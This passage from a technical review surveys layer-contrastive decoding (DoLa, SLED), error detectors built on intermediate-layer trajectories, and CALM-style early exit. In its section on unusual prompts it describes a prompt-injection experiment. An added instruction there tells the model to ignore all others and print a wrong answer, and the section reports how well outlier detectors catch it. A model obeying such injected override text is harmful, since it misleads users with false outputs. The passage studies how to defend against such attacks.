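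The comparison also put DoLa at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues let it choose from all the early layers, although they had confirmed that a larger set of candidates makes it worse, and they turned off the repetition penalty on the reasoning tasks. For Gemma-7B, they report that DoLa lowered the FACTOR score from 60.4 to 36.1, whereas Sakai and colleagues found that it raised the score from 60.5 to 63.3. The embedding layer probably explains much of the difference. Gemma uses the same weights for its embedding and unembedding, so decoding the embedding layer mostly returns the input token. Sakai and colleagues excluded that layer, as Chuang and colleagues had recommended for models that share these weights.

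### Contrast or cutoff?

Both DoLa and SLED do two things at once: they contrast layers, and they discard tokens the final layer considers unlikely. An ablation in the SLED paper makes it possible to separate the two, although Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence that the method is robust. They varied the strength $\alpha$ and the number $k$ of tokens kept, on part of FACTOR. With $k = 20$, the accuracies were:

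| Model | Ordinary decoding | SLED, α = 0.01 | SLED, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 66.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 64.0 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

At a temperature of 1, $\alpha = 0.01$ can change a logit by at most 0.01, which practically switches off the contrast. Yet nearly all of the gain remains, so it must come from the cutoff. Each token outside the top 20 lowers a continuation's score by about 1,000 points, so SLED ranks the four continuations first by how many such tokens they contain. This may be a better way to score FACTOR than adding up log-probabilities, but it uses no information from the early layers.

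DoLa's multiple-choice scores have a similar complication, because Chuang and colleagues also assign −1000 to tokens below the threshold. Scoring with the threshold alone would show how much it contributes. The random-layer result suggests that the threshold doesn't fully explain DoLa's scores, since using the same threshold with a badly chosen layer lowered the score.

On TruthfulQA there is a further detail. Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax there and simply added up the raw log ratios, because this worked better. In LLaMA-7B, MC2 rose from 40.6 to 52.2 with the softmax and to 63.8 without it, so half of the gain depends on this choice. An ordinary log-probability is never positive, which means that every extra token lowers an answer's score. A log ratio can be positive. If the early distribution is flat over $V$ tokens, the ratio becomes

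$$\log \frac{q_N(v)}{1/V} = \log q_N(v) + \log V$$

For LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is a bonus of about 10.4 nats for every token that passes the threshold. A ten-token answer would get 52 nats more than a five-token one. If true answers in TruthfulQA are longer than false ones, the bonus alone could raise the score. An easy way to check this would be to add the same bonus per token to ordinary log-probabilities.

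Researchers have studied the cutoff more thoroughly in models that describe images, where decoding contrasts two inputs, such as a clean and a noisy image, instead of two layers. In an ablation in *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), 51.3% of captions mentioned an absent object under plain sampling. Contrasting with a noisy image lowered this to 48.0% with the cutoff, but the rate was 51.9% without it. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the cutoff helps by removing so many tokens that sampling almost always picks the most probable one.

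*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size. Captions were at least as accurate as with the contrast. The contrast raised the scores of absent objects as often as it lowered them.

These findings apply to DoLa only when it samples. Chuang and colleagues generated their free-form answers to TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and GSM8K by always taking the highest-scoring token. The threshold never removes the final layer's top token, so alone it would have changed nothing in those tests. The gains must come from the contrast or the repetition penalty. The penalty alone is unlikely to explain the gains on the two reasoning tasks, StrategyQA and GSM8K, because Chuang and colleagues found that it made ordinary decoding worse. But DoLa may need the penalty. Zhang and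 colleagues found that Llama-2-13B scored 66.1% on StrategyQA with ordinary decoding, 65.6% with DoLa and no penalty, and 67.2% with DoLa and a penalty of 1.2.

### Newer models and newer variants

Sakai and colleagues' rerun supports the original multiple-choice results for most models. DoLa raised MC1 in all ten, by 1.6 to 9.3 points, and raised the FACTOR score on Wikipedia text in eight. In Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the FACTOR score from 52.4 to 40.4. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three other rules that choose the layer from attention patterns gave TruthfulQA scores within 0.2 points of DoLa's. One would expect such small differences if the early readings are so flat that it makes no difference which one DoLa subtracts.

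Results were less consistent for Llama-2 chat models. Bi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that DoLa raised MC2 but lowered MC1 in the 7B version. MC1 fell from 37.6 to 32.9 in the first study and from 35.6 to 33.4 in the second. Bi and colleagues also checked individual facts in longer texts. DoLa lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3% in the 7B model but raised it from 52.5% to 59.8% in the 13B model.

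Yu and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned Llama 3 models and chose DoLa's settings using validation data for each benchmark. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | TruthfulQA: truthful | TruthfulQA: informative | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.9 → 79.1 | 42.0 → 66.5 | 67.0 → 67.3 | 77.2 → 78.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.8 → 72.0 | 44.7 → 74.2 | 52.3 → 52.3 | 66.0 → 66.4 |
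| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.4 → 57.3 | 51.3 → 89.2 | 33.4 → 33.4 | 35.9 → 36.4 |

DoLa made all three models more informative but less truthful. Yu and colleagues multiply the percentages of informative and truthful answers to get an overall score, which rose from 37 to 53 in the largest model even though it gave more false answers. On TriviaQA, where an answer is either right or wrong, DoLa changed almost nothing.

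The contrast with TriviaQA also points to a limit of TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776 (the right date is August 2). A method that penalizes tokens that become likely in early layers could do well on such questions without helping on ordinary ones, where the familiar answer is usually correct.

Huang and colleagues included DoLa among five ways to reduce confident factual errors without retraining. None of the five removed more than about 8% of these errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. DoLa's threshold almost guarantees this result for DoLa. If the model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.95, no alternative passes the threshold at $\alpha = 0.1$, so DoLa cannot change the answer.

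Changing one token is often not enough to correct an answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined questions that models failed to answer correctly even though the right answer could be decoded from their middle layers. Strengthening the right answer inside Llama-3.1-8B recovered the answer's first token in 85% of these failures, but the complete answer in only 38%.

Most of the newer variants change what gets subtracted. Yu and colleagues' PruneCD uses a copy of the model with a few layers removed. The copy still runs the last layers, so its output is in the right form for the unembedding. Its entropy was 2.27 nats, close to the full model's 1.37, and on average the two shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PruneCD raised truthfulness from 88.9% to 92.8% and GSM8K from 77.2% to 81.4%, but TriviaQA only from 67.0% to 67.5%. Yu and colleagues choose which layers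 to remove by how much removing each one lowers the MC1 score on TruthfulQA validation questions, so the method no longer relies on knowledge entering at a particular depth, but it does depend on the benchmark used to select the layers.

Other variants extrapolate the trend across layers. Das, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, question whether the final layer is the most reliable reference and extrapolate the probabilities of important tokens past that layer. He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, fit a straight line to each token's logits across the layers and report gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA and 7.3% on GSM8K. Extrapolation depends even more on the late layers moving in the right direction. If those layers are replacing a true answer with a false one, continuing the trend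 moves the prediction further from the truth.

Applying these methods to a new model usually means tuning them again. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to update SLED's code for recent models and search for new settings for each one. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that DoLa's results on models that process sound were inconsistent and sometimes worse than those of ordinary decoding. Methods that altered the audio input helped more.

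## Detecting errors from the path a prediction takes across layers

Decoding methods such as DoLa use the differences between layers to change an answer. Error detectors leave the answer unchanged and flag it if its path through the layers resembles those of earlier mistakes. Several research groups have built these detectors, mostly for hallucinations, which are answers that are false or that the supplied text doesn't support. The detectors do much better than chance, but part of their success comes from the model's final confidence, because every path ends with the model's final output. Finding out how much the earlier layers add requires a careful comparison with final confidence alone.

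### What the path could reveal

Suppose a model with $L$ layers outputs the token $y$, and a lens reads the distribution $p_l$ after layer $l$. The simplest feature is the probability curve, which lists $p_1(y), \dots, p_L(y)$. Two others are the entropy of the whole distribution at each layer and the rank of $y$:

$$r_l(y) = 1 + |\{v : p_l(v) > p_l(y)\}|$$

A single number can also summarize the curve. It could be the saturation layer or the number of late reversals, which are changes of the leading token in, say, the last quarter of the layers.

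Here are two invented answers from a model with 32 layers. Both end with a probability of 0.70.

| After layer | A: probability | A: rank | A: entropy (bits) | B: probability | B: rank | B: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.03 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.04 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 24 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.10 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 28 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 2 | 2.1 |
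| 32 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.6 |

A and B end with the same confidence, but A's probability rose around layer 20 and B's only after layer 28. At layer 28 the entropy was already fairly low and B ranked second, so most of the probability must have been on another token, which B overtook in the last layers. Rank has a practical advantage over probability and entropy, because a badly scaled readout distorts both of them but doesn't change the order of the tokens.

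The path alone does not show which answer is right. The late reversal in B could correct a mistake or introduce one, and late saturation may only mean that two tokens had similar probabilities. A detector therefore needs labelled examples to learn which paths tend to end in errors.

Testing whether the path helps detect errors also requires comparing answers with the same final confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a final probability of 0.70, and 70 are right. Final confidence can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose 50 of the answers followed a path like A's and 45 of those were right, while the other 50 followed a path like B's and only 25 were right. Sorting by path would then give an AUROC of 0.74, and the increase over 0.5 would come from information in the earlier layers.

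The gain from using trajectories may be small for ordinary next-token prediction. Each layer's output stays in the running sum, so the last layers can often detect how the prediction developed. If paths like B's reliably led to worse next-token predictions, training would tend to lower the final probability of those predictions. Trajectories could help more where final confidence is a poor guide, such as when judging whether a statement is true or when instruction tuning has made a model overconfident.

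### When a model fails to recall a fact it knows

Detecting false answers from layer-by-layer curves goes back to Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They wrote several prompts for each of a set of facts about people, places and products. They then looked for facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right with one prompt and wrong with another, so missing knowledge couldn't explain the error. For example, the model gave mathematics as Isaac Barrow's field of expertise. But when a question about his professional field came before the text to complete, the model output that the field was unclear from the biographical information.

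With the tuned lens, the probability of a correct answer typically stayed near zero in the early layers and jumped at about layer 20 of 32. Wrong outputs had no such jump, and the tuned lens often showed their first token from the earliest layers on. With the logit lens, wrong outputs became readable only in the last two layers.

For each type of fact, Jiang and colleagues found the layer at which the right answer most often ranked first. Averaged over the types, the right answer ranked first at that layer in 78% of the successful runs and 31% of the failed ones. In most failures, therefore, the model seems not to have recalled the right answer. In some, though, the right answer rose around layer 20 and then another answer overtook it, as in the cases of overthinking described earlier.

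They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the output token's probability curves. The classifier does not use the right answer as input. With the logit-lens and tuned-lens curves together, its accuracy was 87.9% on Llama-2-7B-chat, 87.8% on the 13B version, 86.5% on OPT-6.7B and 82.2% on Pythia-6.9B. For Pythia, the tuned-lens curves alone gave the lowest accuracy, 76.4%. They describe the classifier as linear but say they used a software package's default settings, which produce a nonlinear one.

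The classifier may partly be detecting what kind of token the model produced. Of about 200 wrong outputs that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand, only about half named a wrong entity. The rest were irrelevant or, as with Barrow, expressed uncertainty. These replies tend to begin with a common word such as "not", and Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens shows common words in early layers by default. Names do not appear early by default. The contrast between an early appearance and a jump at layer 20 could therefore separate evasive replies from names without detecting whether an answer is true. Training and testing only on outputs that name an entity would prevent the classifier from relying on this difference.

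Jiang and colleagues also report no comparison with final confidence, although the last point of each curve is the output probability. They shuffled all the curves before setting aside 20% for testing, so different wordings of the same fact could end up in both the training and test sets.

### Adding entropy and rank

Later detectors use more features and broader sets of questions. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had six instruction-tuned models answer questions from TriviaQA and MMLU. At each layer they recorded the entropy, the output token's rank, its negative log-probability, and whether that token was among the most probable tokens that together hold 50, 90, 95 or 99% of the probability. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then used these features to predict whether the answer was right. The table compares the forest's AUROC with that of the confidence,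 from 0 to 100, that the model stated after answering.

| Model | TriviaQA: stated confidence | TriviaQA: logit-lens features | MMLU: stated confidence | MMLU: logit-lens features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.590 | 0.798 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.512 | 0.847 | 0.501 | 0.771 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.560 | 0.767 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.557 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.736 | 0.826 | 0.562 | 0.939 |
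| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 | 0.812 | 0.629 | 0.711 |

Stated confidence is a weak baseline for the older models, and the gain over it nearly disappears for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. In the Llama models, for which a tuned lens was available, using it gave slightly lower scores than using the logit lens. This may be because the classifier can learn to correct a constant distortion at each layer.

Liu and colleagues found that the most important features on TriviaQA were the final layer's entropy and the output token's negative log-probability at that layer. They also found that, in all six models, a forest trained on every layer except the last had a higher AUROC than one trained on the last alone. These findings can both be true because the layer just before the last usually gives a similar prediction. A forest without the final layer therefore loses little of the information in final confidence and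 gains the features of about 30 other layers. Measuring what the middle of the network adds would require starting with the final layer's features and adding earlier layers one block at a time.

### Separate readings for attention and MLP outputs

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) reduce each reading to its entropy but take three readings per layer. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream and to what the attention sublayer and the MLP each add to it. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so each example gives 96 numbers, which a small neural network classifies. They read the additions separately because attention might bring in one candidate from the prompt while the MLP retrieves a different one from memory, and their sum could hide the disagreement. These separate readings aren't predictions, though, because the final normalization brings every vector to a standard length, so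 a tiny addition that barely affects the model can give as low an entropy as a large one.

Yang and colleagues tested TriLens on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using four sets of questions with 10,000 examples from each, half of them wrong. Its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 and averaged 0.91, compared with an average of 0.63 for perplexity and 0.68 for the output's mean entropy over the scored text. The best earlier detector they tested, ICR Probe, which also uses one number per layer, scored 12 points lower than TriLens on average. The divergence between each layer and the output, which DoLa uses to choose a layer, was also a weaker signal, scoring between 0.76 and 0.89 as a set of features. Adding it to the entropies barely changed the results.

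Depth accounts for only part of the gap between 0.91 and 0.68. Yang and colleagues also report the best result from the residual stream's entropy at a single layer. In four combinations of model and dataset, that layer was the last, where the lens reads the model's output. This allows a step-by-step comparison. HotpotQA consists of questions that require several facts.

| Model and dataset | Last layer's entropy | Residual-stream entropy, all layers | Adding attention and MLP outputs |
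|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.943 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.810 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.760 | 0.888 | 0.924 |

For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the last layer's entropy alone scores 0.834. Adding the trajectory of the residual stream raises the score by only 0.02, and adding the separate readings raises it by another 0.03. The entropy baseline in the main comparison scored 0.593 for the same model and dataset. Both are entropies of the same model's output, so the difference probably comes from which positions they cover. With Qwen, the earlier layers add considerably more, especially on HotpotQA.

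The other two datasets are HaluEval, which pairs questions with right and hallucinated answers, and SQuAD2, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The best single layers came much earlier on these datasets. For Gemma-2-9B, they were the second and third of 42 layers, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75. These scores more likely reflect differences in wording, length or topic between right and wrong examples than factual checking, which is unlikely to happen by the third layer.

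That would be easy to miss in this setup, because the model read examples from two datasets that were already labelled, and the detector had to recognize them. A deployed detector has to judge answers that the model chose itself, all of which it found probable. Errors in those answers are likely to be harder to detect, and a test on freshly generated answers would show how much harder.

### A score that depends on the right answer

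The difference between reading and predicting matters even more for *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo. *LayerLens* reports that trajectories predict correctness better than final softmax probability does, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.778 on 32,453 tokens of news, scientific abstracts, children's stories and tweets. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers.

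The score combines three features of a token's rank: the fraction of layer-to-layer steps on which the rank improves ($M$), how early the token enters the top 100 ($E$), and the fraction of layers it spends in the top ten ($P$). The uncertainty is

$$U = 1 - (\alpha M + \beta E + \gamma P)$$

with weights from a logistic regression. The weight on $P$ is 0.861, so the score mostly measures how long the token stays near the top.

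But the token in question is the correct next token, which isn't known when a model is in use. Using it also makes the score partly circular. By exact match, a prediction is right exactly when the correct token ranks first after the last layer, so that rank alone would have an AUROC of 1.0. By comparison, 0.815 is low, and it is no evidence that a detector without access to the correct token would beat softmax probability. Rathi also fitted the weights on the full corpus, so the result doesn't come from held-out text.

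Two other results favour final confidence. When the softmax probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, where a second signal would be most useful, softmax had an AUROC of 0.837 and the trajectory score had 0.601, even though the trajectory score had access to the answer. Rathi highlights tokens that rise only in the last quarter of the layers, 86.1% of which were errors even when synonyms counted as correct. These tokens had an average softmax probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens that rose early, although softmax supposedly can't detect these cases.

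An error here is a prediction that differs from the next word in the text. When that word was a verb, it never ranked first at any layer in 81% of cases. If a story continues "The girl" with "laughed" and the model predicts "smiled", the prediction counts as an error, though it isn't a false answer. Correctly predicting the next word of a myth counts as a success, even though the myth is false. An AUROC for next-token errors therefore can't be used as an AUROC for false answers.

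### Deciding whether to run a tool call

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) provides the fairest comparison with final confidence. It studies models that call software tools, where a wrong call might delete a file or send an unwanted email. The model needs to estimate the chance that its call is right and decide whether to run it.

Suppose a correct call is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and a wrong call is worth a negative amount $f$. Running a call with a probability $\hat{p}$ of being right pays off on average if $\hat{p} + (1 - \hat{p})f > 0$, which means

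$$\hat{p} > \frac{-f}{1 - f}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, and 0.9 if it does nine times as much harm.

To estimate $\hat{p}$, Subramani and colleagues used the logit lens to decode text from every intermediate layer and measured its similarity to the final call. Similarity rose in the last third of the layers, and the text still changed noticeably in the last layer. They trained a random forest to combine these similarities with the raw confidence, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that specify the call. They used 1,500 examples involving 50 tools for training and 750 more for testing.

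They compared it with the raw confidence and with two recalibrated versions, fitted on the same examples to match how often calls at each confidence level are right. The table shows the average payoff per call over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and includes only the better of the two recalibrated versions.

| Model | Raw confidence | Recalibrated confidence | With intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
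| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.144 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.127 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.458 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

Recalibration alone accounts for between 80 and 95% of the improvement over raw confidence. It also reduced calibration error from between 0.18 and 0.31 to 0.05 or less, about as low as with the intermediate layers. The intermediate layers improve the ranking of the calls. This mattered most at the threshold of 0.5, where the agent using the forest earned between 0.071 and 0.100 per call, compared with at most 0.033 using recalibrated confidence. The gain was statistically significant for all three models. At the threshold of 0.9, the agent earned between 0.013 and 0.024 with the forest and 0 with recalibrated confidence, the same as an agent that never acts. This gain was significant only for the two larger models.

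Final confidence was still the most important single feature, about three times as important as any other in the forest for Llama-3-8B. Similarities from the second half of the layers helped more than those from the first half.

These tests counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched a reference generated by GPT-3.5, so some calls marked wrong may have worked. As with next-token errors, the detector learns to predict agreement with the reference, even if the reference is wrong.

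### Detecting unusual prompts

A trajectory can also show that a prompt is unusual, even without labelled errors to train on. Belrose and colleagues tested this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they used the tuned lens to record the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. They then fitted standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts only.

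With one of these, the local outlier factor, the AUROC was 1.00 on five tasks, including BoolQ and the sentiment test SST-2, and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. The logit lens did worse on most tasks, with an AUROC of 0.61 on both BoolQ and SST-2. Detection worked best where the attack lowered accuracy most. The message cut accuracy from 67% to 0% on BoolQ, but only from 96% to 63% on the science questions of SciQ, where the AUROC was 0.64.

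A simpler method, which measures how far the hidden state at the middle layer lies from those of normal prompts, did about as well. It scored 1.00 on the same five tasks and on a sixth, and the tuned-lens detector clearly beat it only on ARC-Challenge, with 0.81 against 0.57. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two. They didn't test a detector that used only the final probabilities of the options, though it might also have caught an attack that changes nearly every answer. All the attacks used the same message, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a subtler attack.

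Detectors of unusual prompts can also respond to a prompt's style rather than its intent. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) measured how steadily entropy at an intermediate layer fell from token to token. This measure separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with a mean AUROC of 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but the AUROC dropped to about 0.35 when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

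### New datasets and new models

A classifier trained on one dataset might learn that dataset's quirks. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on each of their four datasets and testing on the others. The average AUROC was 0.848, compared with 0.907 when training and testing on the same dataset, so the signal isn't specific to one dataset. But the superficial differences that make wrong examples detectable in the first few layers would also transfer if the datasets share them.

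Transfer was weaker for tool calls. When Subramani and colleagues held out one tool at a time and trained on the other 49, their forest did no better than recalibrated confidence. The comparison slightly favours recalibration, which was fitted on examples of every tool. Still, for an agent that regularly has to use new tools, recalibration is simpler and might provide most of the benefit.

Transfer between models is harder still. The studies trained a separate classifier for each model, and a curve with 32 points doesn't fit a classifier built for 28. Rescaling depth to run from 0 to 1 would fix this mismatch, but the most informative layers would still sit at different relative depths. On SQuAD2, Yang and colleagues found the most informative single layer at about 5% of the depth in Gemma-2-9B, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 35% in Llama-3-8B. For detectors that rely on one layer, *Automatic Layer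 Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) proposes choosing it by the number of dimensions along which the hidden states vary. Without such a method, choosing the layer for a new model would require labelled errors from that model.

### Errors with a normal trajectory

All these detectors depend on wrong answers taking a different path from right ones. Failed recall may produce a different path, but a misconception learned from the training text might not. If thousands of documents repeat the same false date, the model can retrieve it just as it retrieves a true one, with confidence jumping in the middle layers and staying steady afterwards. This fits the finding in *The Alignment Paradox* that highly confident answers follow nearly the same path whether they are right or wrong.

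Jiang and colleagues chose only facts that the model got right with at least one wording, so their data exclude wrong answers that the model repeats however the question is worded. TriviaQA and MMLU do include such errors, but an AUROC over all questions combines them with low-confidence guesses, which are easier to detect.

A direct test would use only questions that a model answers the same way under many wordings, pair right and wrong answers of equal final confidence, and measure the detector's AUROC on the pairs. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5, trajectories would detect unstable answers but not false answers that the model gives consistently. Detecting those would require checking them against an outside source.

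## Using intermediate confidence to stop computation early

Unlike an error detector, which can wait until the model has finished, early exit has to use intermediate predictions while the model is running. After each layer, the program either emits the current top token or runs the next layer. If the top token has settled on "Paris" by layer 20 of 32, stopping there skips more than a third of the layers. But the program can't identify the saturation layer without running the later layers, so it needs a signal it can compute from the layers it has already run.

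### Three signals for stopping

Much of the later work builds on CALM, the method that Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed at Google. CALM computes a score $c_l$ after each layer and exits at the first layer where the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$:

$$l_{\mathrm{exit}} = \min\{\, l : c_l \ge \lambda \,\}$$

If no score reaches the threshold, all the layers run. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores:

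$$c_l^{\mathrm{softmax}} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad c_l^{\mathrm{state}} = \cos(h_l, h_{l-1}), \qquad c_l^{\mathrm{class}} = \sigma(w \cdot h_l + b)$$

The softmax score is the difference in probability between the two most probable tokens at that layer. The state score measures how little the most recent layer changed the hidden state's direction. The third score comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final one, with $\sigma$ mapping the classifier's output to the range from 0 to 1.

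The three confidence measures require very different amounts of computation. With hidden states of 512 entries and a vocabulary of 32,000, the margin takes about 16 million multiplications per layer, the cosine about 1,500 and the classifier about 500. The next layer can start while the margin is being computed, so the margin adds a lot of arithmetic but relatively little time. On news summaries, CALM with the margin ran an average of 5.73 of 8 decoder layers per token. It was about 1.4 times as fast as the full model, even though its decoder did more than twice as much arithmetic.

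### From a guarantee to a threshold

Users care about the whole text, while the threshold applies to single tokens. CALM connects the two by letting the user set a tolerance $\delta$ for how much the early-exit text may differ from the full model's text, on a scale $D$ from 0 to 1. It then looks for a threshold that satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\mathrm{early}}, Y_{\mathrm{full}})] \le \delta\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

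The outer probability is over the random choice of $n$ calibration prompts, and Schuster and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05. For each candidate threshold, they measure the average difference $\hat{E}$ on those prompts and test whether the true average could still exceed $\delta$. When $\hat{E}$ is below $\delta$, a simple version of the test gives the p-value

$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

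Here is an invented case with 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10.

| Threshold | Average difference | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.00006 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.007 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 | Stop |

The procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first failure. Here it returns 0.90 because 0.85 fails. The average of 0.07 at 0.85 is within the tolerance, but an average that low could be luck. Testing this way keeps the chance of accepting any bad threshold below 5%. If the strictest threshold fails, the full model runs every time.

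The guarantee applies to the average across texts, so with a tolerance of 0.10, nine texts out of ten could be identical to the full model's and the tenth completely different. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so it does not extend to legal contracts if the threshold was calibrated on news articles. It covers only agreement with the full model's text, which may itself be wrong. A second version uses reference answers and limits how much worse the early-exit text may be than the full model's.

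The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor estimates. If the scores are useless, the threshold becomes so strict that stopping early saves no computation.

Schuster and colleagues also let the threshold fall as the text gets longer, because an early mistake can affect more of the tokens that follow. For output position $t$ and maximum length $N$, the threshold is

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\, e^{-\tau t/N}$$

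limited to the range from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\tau = 4$, it falls from 0.82 to about 0.72.

### CALM's results

The main tests used a T5 model with an encoder, which reads the input, and an 8-layer decoder, which writes the output. Schuster and colleagues trained it with a loss at every decoder layer. With a tolerance of 0.10, the average number of decoder layers and the estimated speedup were:

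| Signal | News summaries | English to French | Questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax margin | 5.73 (1.41×) | 3.35 (2.01×) | 1.65 (1.63×) |
| State similarity | 8.00 (1.00×) | 7.68 (1.00×) | 2.00 (1.68×) |
| Classifier | 7.16 (1.42×) | 5.50 (2.05×) | 2.59 (1.10×) |

The margin needed the fewest layers on every task. The classifier's speedups are hard to reconcile with its layer counts, since skipping a tenth of the decoder's layers shouldn't make the whole model 1.42 times as fast. Schuster and colleagues estimated speed on only 200 examples, so the layer counts are probably more reliable. The largest speedup, 3.5 times with an average of 1.73 layers per summary token, came from allowing the quality score against reference summaries to drop by up to 0.05.

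They also tested an oracle rule that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final one. On summaries, it used only 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 for overlap with the reference summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Real systems can't use this rule because it requires knowing the final prediction in advance, but the result shows how much computation a better signal could save in this model. The model was small, trained for early exits and fine-tuned on each task, so the result is weak evidence of what a large general-purpose model could save.

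### The states that skipped layers leave out

When a model generates token 50, attention at layer 25 uses cached vectors, called keys and values, that were computed from the states of earlier tokens at that layer. If token 49 exited after layer 8, the cache has no entries for it in the layers above.

CALM copies the exit layer's hidden state to each skipped layer, which computes its own keys and values from the copy. This takes much less computation than running the full layer. The oracle's score of 38.24 includes this approximation, so the copying did almost no harm. When Schuster and colleagues copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02, because each layer computes keys and values with its own matrices and can't use those from another layer.

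Miao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models*, built the copying method into vLLM, a program that processes many requests together. A batch can skip the remaining layers only when every request in it is ready. If each of eight requests had an independent 80% chance of being ready by layer 6, the whole batch would be ready only 17% of the time. In their quality tests on a 12-layer T5, the state-similarity rule skipped 57% of the layers, but throughput rose by only 25%. On the 8-layer version, it skipped the same share and throughput rose by 11%. (One of their other figures implies a gain of 59%, which contradicts their stated maximum of 25% and is probably a misprint.)

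*EE-LLM* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to compute the missing states later instead of approximating them. One keeps a list of recent tokens with missing states and runs them through the layers together with the next token, which takes little extra time on a graphics processor. The other spreads the layers over several processors. When a token exits early, the first processor starts on the next token while the others finish the previous one. Every token still goes through every layer, so this second method saves time but not computation.

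### A threshold at work

Chen and colleagues trained a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, with extra outputs after layers 8 and 16. For the prompt "The capital of China is", they published the model's top token and that token's probability at each output. The full model continued the prompt with "Beijing. The capital of the United States is Washington, D.C." Here are six of the 18 tokens, with the output at which computation would stop if the top probability had to reach 0.8.

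| After layer 8 | After layer 16 | Final layer | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| located (0.116) | Be (0.202) | Be (0.609) | Final |
| ij (0.992) | ij (0.995) | ij (0.996) | 8 |
| capital (0.074) | capital (0.125) | capital (0.102) | Final |
| of (0.757) | of (0.832) | of (0.860) | 16 |
| China (0.523) | the (0.094) | the (0.115) | Final |
| Washington (0.877) | Washington (0.992) | Washington (0.989) | 8 |

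With this threshold, seven tokens exit at layer 8, one exits at layer 16 and ten use the whole model. The average is 21.8 layers per token, and the text doesn't change. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would exit at layer 8 with "China" and start repeating the prompt.

A threshold of 0.8 also wastes a lot of computation. For all ten tokens that ran to the end, the top token at layer 16 was already the final one. For six of them, this was already true at layer 8. An oracle would have needed an average of 9.8 layers. The word "capital" never gets a probability above 0.125, however many layers run, because many other words could start that sentence. A probability threshold can't distinguish this kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about what the later layers will do.

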